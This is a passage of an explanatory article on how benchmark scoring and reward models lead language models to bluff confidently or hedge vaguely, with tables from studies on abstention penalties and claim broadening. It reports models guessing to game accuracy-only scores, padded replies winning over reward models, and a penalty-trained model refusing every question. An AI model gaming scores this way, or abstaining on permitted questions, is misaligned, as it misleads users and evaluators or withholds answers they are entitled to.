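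"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where an AI judge scores replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 for failing to help the user, while a reply judged fair despite factual errors earns 5 or 6.

This kind of grading discourages vague answers as well as abstention. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". The vaguer reply could be true, but a grader who expects an exact date would mark it wrong. In the bridge example, "the nineteenth century" scored best because any true reply earned the full point. If only the exact year had counted, "1847" would have scored best even though it was probably wrong. Rewarding correct answers can therefore make a model vague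 or make it bluff, depending on which answers the grader accepts.

The choice of score can also reverse the ranking of two models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked the questions once without mentioning the score and once after telling the models to guess if unsure, because only right answers would earn credit.

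| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |

Without an instruction to guess, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave almost four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer had lost a point, GPT-5-mini would have scored far higher. Adding a sentence about the score that told GPT-5-mini to guess almost stopped it from abstaining, without any retraining. It became slightly more accurate than o4-mini, but its wrong answers rose by 56 percentage points and its right answers by only 6, so abstaining had been the better choice on most of those questions.

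This doesn't prove that benchmarks made models guess in the first place. OpenAI says in its post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations do not directly cause false answers, but that most of them encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues describe an indirect influence, in which developers use benchmark scores to choose data, model designs and training methods. The link is more direct in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, because the right-or-wrong mark is the reward.

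Confident errors can also start in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that likelihood training can produce them even when the training text contains no mistakes. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, but someone else's may appear only in one obituary. A base model learns that people state birthdays as dates, so it gives a plausible date even when it hasn't learned the right one. In a simplified setting, the error rate of a model with well-calibrated probabilities is at least about the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict its training text badly where people usually give a date, so likelihood training pushes models away from that generic reply.

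### When a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns it an average of

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

This is greater than zero when *p*(1 + *k*) is greater than *k*, so the model should answer only if

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

With no penalty for errors, a system should always answer. The confidence threshold for answering is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3, which is the figure in *Nature*.) A system that is 40% sure the bridge opened in 1847 should name the year if the penalty is less than two-thirds of a point and abstain if it is more.

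No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up elevator capacity limit. They propose stating the penalty in the question, as some school exams do.

To see how this would affect developers' choices, they tried a simple safeguard on four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they disagreed, the safeguard replaced the answer with an abstention. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the score without the safeguard, then with it.

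| Model | Accuracy | Score if errors cost 1 point | Same score, with the rule stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would reject the safeguard for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it for all four if they deducted a point for each error. Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models did not adjust enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to refuse every question.

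In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found even less response to stated penalties. They gave 11 leading models mathematics, medical and science questions and warned them that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for an error. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. The two studies' results may differ because they used different models and questions. Models may detect a gap in their knowledge, such as an obscure date, more easily than a mistake in their own reasoning.

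### Training on the new score

Since warnings had so little effect, Mohamadi and colleagues built the penalty into training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. They used ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and, for a wrong answer, minus the penalty. They called the method Reinforced Hesitation and ran it with six penalties from 0 to 20.

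With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. These models abstained on roughly 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones, so they had learned to distinguish the puzzles they were likely to get wrong. Every run used the same model and data, with nearly identical other settings, which makes this very direct evidence that a score can change how often a model answers.

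Some of the new caution was excessive. The model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up answering "I don't know" to everything, which earns zero. But the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 points when scored with a penalty of 20, so refusing everything was far from the best policy under that score, and training had failed to find a better one. The model trained with a penalty of 10 had also been abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles after about 80 steps, but by step 300 this had dropped to about 10%.

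Even the mildest penalty may have made the model too cautious. With a penalty of 1, it should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. The trained model solved 77.5% of the puzzles and abstained on 19.5%. When the researchers repeated each puzzle until the model answered, up to 64 times, it solved 92.5% and abstained on 0.5%. About four in five of the extra answers were right, well above the 50% threshold. But repetition gave the model more chances to find a solution, so if forced to answer on a single try, it might have been right less often.

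Abstention had a greater downside on MATH, a dataset of competition problems. The researchers trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, and tested it on 2,538 of the harder problems.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% | **0.81** | 0.25 |
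| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | **0.35** |

(Some of the percentages follow from the others by subtraction, and the scores follow from the percentages.)

A penalty of 1 point per error cut wrong answers by about 5 percentage points and right answers by only 1. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers by about 9 percentage points and right answers by 26, so the model gave up about three right answers for every error it avoided. That trade is worthwhile if an error loses 10 points, but not if it loses 1. A user who didn't know the penalty would probably call the model evasive.

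Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train a single model to adapt to the penalty stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained only on the average penalty did slightly better. This limited adaptation is a problem for general assistants, because the same model has to answer trivia questions, where a guess is harmless, and medical questions, where it may not be.

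### Replacing doubtful details with broader claims

Models trained with Reinforced Hesitation had to answer in full or abstain, because the score gave no credit for a true but less specific answer. Other systems can make a claim broader when their confidence in it is low.

In conformal linguistic calibration, Jiang and colleagues have a model answer the same question 100 times and group the answers by meaning. They start with the most common answer and add the ones closest to it. For example, if a model usually dates Brexit to 2020 but sometimes to 2019 or 2016, they add 2019 first. Another model then writes a claim that covers the chosen answers and excludes the rest. The claim becomes broader as it has to cover more of the 100 answers. They use questions with known answers to decide how many it should cover to reach a chosen accuracy with high probability.

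Accuracy rose as the claims became broader, both on SimpleQA and on real search queries, and on new questions it stayed within the predicted range. The researchers had changed SimpleQA's grading instructions, however, so that any true claim counted as correct, however much broader it was than the reference answer. This was reasonable for their purpose, but the accuracy figures alone don't show whether a broad claim is useful or empty.

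TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, scores answers separately for truth and informativeness, because a model could get a perfect truth score by saying nothing.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a small model to do the rewriting in one step, and their examples include both good and bad results. The model left "The united states was founded on July 4th, 1776" unchanged even when they asked for high confidence. For a man named Miguel Díaz, it first sensibly reduced his birth date from "May 8, 1994" to "the year 1994". When they asked for more confidence, it wrote that he was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which drops the year and tells the reader almost nothing. Without training, the model did even worse, tending to replace names with "someone" or "something".

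*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measured how much information such changes lose. Its method, selective abstraction, is for long answers such as biographies.

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into single claims.
2. It rates its confidence in each claim.
3. For every claim below a chosen level of confidence, it writes a series of broader versions and rates those too.
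4. It keeps the most specific version that reaches the chosen level, or drops the claim if none does.
5. It joins the remaining claims into a new answer.

They illustrate the idea with a 2023 mistake by Google's chatbot Bard, which stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The less specific claim that the telescope has taken pictures of such planets would have been true and still worth saying.

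One measure of the information in a claim is based on how many people or things the claim could describe. If *N* is the number of people in a large database and *n* is the number who fit the claim, the information is 1 − log *n* / log *N*. This equals the bits in the claim divided by the bits needed to pick out one person. Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. Replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the birthplace keeps none.

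Goren and colleagues compared broadening claims with deleting them on five models by plotting the share of unsupported claims against the share of information kept. The area under this curve is smaller when a method makes fewer errors for the same amount of information. Broadening gave a smaller area than deleting, by an average of 20.7% on biographies and 13.2% on questions about other subjects. The largest gain was for GPT-5.2's biographies, where the area fell from 11.6 to 7.5. Simply telling models to match their level of detail to their confidence worked much less well, leaving about 12 points more errors on biographies and 10 points more on the other questions for the same amount of information.

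In a separate comparison, human and AI judges generally preferred the revised answers to the originals, although the strength of the preference depended on the model. This gives some support to the second part of the proposed common cause, because a less specific reply can win approval when it contains fewer errors. But selective abstraction removes only low-confidence details, so the result doesn't suggest that judges would prefer an answer that was vague throughout.

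A simpler approach is to leave doubtful facts out. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the user specify what share of a biography's facts should be right, such as 90%. To create training examples, the researchers had a model write biographies, then removed the facts it was least sure of until the rest met the target. They trained Mistral-7B, a small model, on these edited biographies. The table shows how often its biographies met each target.

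| Method | 80% of facts right | 90% of facts right | All facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Instruction only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Instruction and training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Training helped most with the strictest target, but more than three-quarters of the biographies still missed it. The trained model was more likely to get at least 90% of its facts right when the user asked for 100% than when the user asked for 90%, since a biography without errors meets both targets. Training had made the model more careful, but it could not aim for a particular level of reliability.

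Gong and colleagues report that the trained model gave more information at a given level of accuracy. However, they define information in two ways. One is the number of confirmed facts relative to length, and the other is the total number of facts, with invented facts counted the same as real ones.

### Retraining reward models to mark down vagueness

Most requests to an assistant have no answer key. The score comes from a reward model, so the equivalent experiment is to change which replies the reward model scores highly. Retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted vagueness, along with length, jargon, flattery and list formatting.

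Averaged over the five features, the gap between how often reward models and people chose the reply with the exaggerated feature fell from 20.5 points to 10.0, and the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% of pairs to 32.5%. Most of the drop in disagreement was in vagueness, where it fell 23 points, compared with an average of about 3 points for the other four features. The preference for vague replies was comparatively easy to train away, which suggests that learning from ratings does not inevitably produce it.

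Always penalizing all five features would create a new mismatch between the reward models and human preferences, because people sometimes like these features. In a sample of the reward models' original training data, people chose a reply with structure, such as a list, over one without it 65.5% of the time, and a reply with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time.

The improvement is in the scores that reward models give to prepared replies. Testing whether the correction makes an assistant less vague would require training two copies of the assistant, one with the original reward model and one with the corrected one.

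### What goes wrong when detail earns credit

A developer could also reward information directly, but a model can score higher on most simple measures of it without giving the reader any more information.

Length is the easiest measure to exploit. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the padded version of a reply in 60.1% of pairs. In one of their examples, the plain version is that exercise improves cardiovascular health, and the padded version is that people "may experience enhanced cardiovascular system functionality". Similarly, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

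Rewarding detail without checking it encourages invention. Goren and colleagues criticize ratings that treat specificity as good in itself, including Google's rating for Meena, which did not measure whether a reply was true. Suppose a system is 40% sure that the bridge opened in 1847 and also makes up a day and month. The day and month add about 8.5 bits, because there are 365 possibilities, but the full date has only about a 1 in 900 chance of being right. A score that counts every bit would still be higher for the full date than for the year alone. The formula used earlier for the bridge gives credit only for true claims. With three points per bit, it would give the full date −0.95 and the year alone 7.77. But a grader has to know when the bridge opened to apply that formula.

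Graders who give credit for honest doubt still need to check whether answers are correct. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, reports how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect result on this measure by answering every question wrongly with 0% confidence.

True information can also be irrelevant. Li and colleagues' early chatbot, which lost points for common replies, sometimes gave unusual ones that had little to do with the prompt. Similarly, a modern assistant that earned points for each true fact could respond to a question about when a bridge opened by adding its height, builder and paint color. Dorst and Mandelkern's measure would give no credit for these additions, because it counts only how many possible answers to the question a reply rules out. To use it on everyday requests,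 a developer would first have to work out what each user wanted to know.
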